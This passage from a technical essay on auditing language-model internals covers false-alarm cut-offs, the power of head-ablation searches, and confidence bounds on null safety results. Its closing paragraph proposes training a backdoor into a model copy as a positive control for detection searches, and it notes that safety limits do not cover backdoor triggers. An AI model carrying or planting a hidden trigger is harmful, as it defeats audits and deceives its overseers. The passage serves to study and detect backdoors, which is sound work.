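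Error control does not help here because it limits false alarms, not misses. Under the noise budget for 100 masks, a cut-off of 34 points would almost eliminate false alarms, but a head with a 28-point effect would have only a 25% chance of passing. Lowering the cut-off to 17 points would raise that chance to 89% and produce about 23 false alarms. The better detection is worth 23 extra evaluations. The strict cut-off belongs in the second stage, when the auditor tests the shortlist on new questions.

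A null result is more useful when reported with the effect size it rules out. With the strict cut-off and 100 masks, a head needs an effect of about 48 points for the search to find it 95% of the time, or about 16 points if there is no background damage from other heads. Refusal heads could have effects this large, since removing refusal can change the score by 90 points or more, but many weaker heads could each fall below the threshold. These figures assume that ablating a head has its full effect even when its backups are left intact.

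Quirke states one null result in this way. In Qwen, adding the pattern for one operation to problems such as (a − b) × c never produced the answer for that operation in 32 attempts. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is

1 − 0.025^(1/32) = 10.9%,

which is below the 30% that Quirke had chosen in advance as the effect to look for. The same formula applies to safety tests. If none of 100 independent replies is harmful, the true rate on prompts of that kind could still be 3.6%. The limit says nothing about prompts of other kinds, including any that contain a backdoor's trigger.

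*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, says there is no agreed way to judge whether a list of components is complete, and calls for better methods of screening thousands of neurons. An auditor can at least check that a search finds components it should find. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mathematics heads L16H21 and L15H13 serve this purpose. A search that missed both would be too weak for its null results to count as much evidence.

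But finding them would only show that the search can detect single heads with strong effects. Quirke's function vector worked in an incomplete prompt but failed against an explicit instruction, so a positive control needs to resemble the real target. To test a search for backdoors, an auditor could train a backdoor into a copy of the model, leave its trigger out of the test prompts, and check whether the search still finds the components involved.
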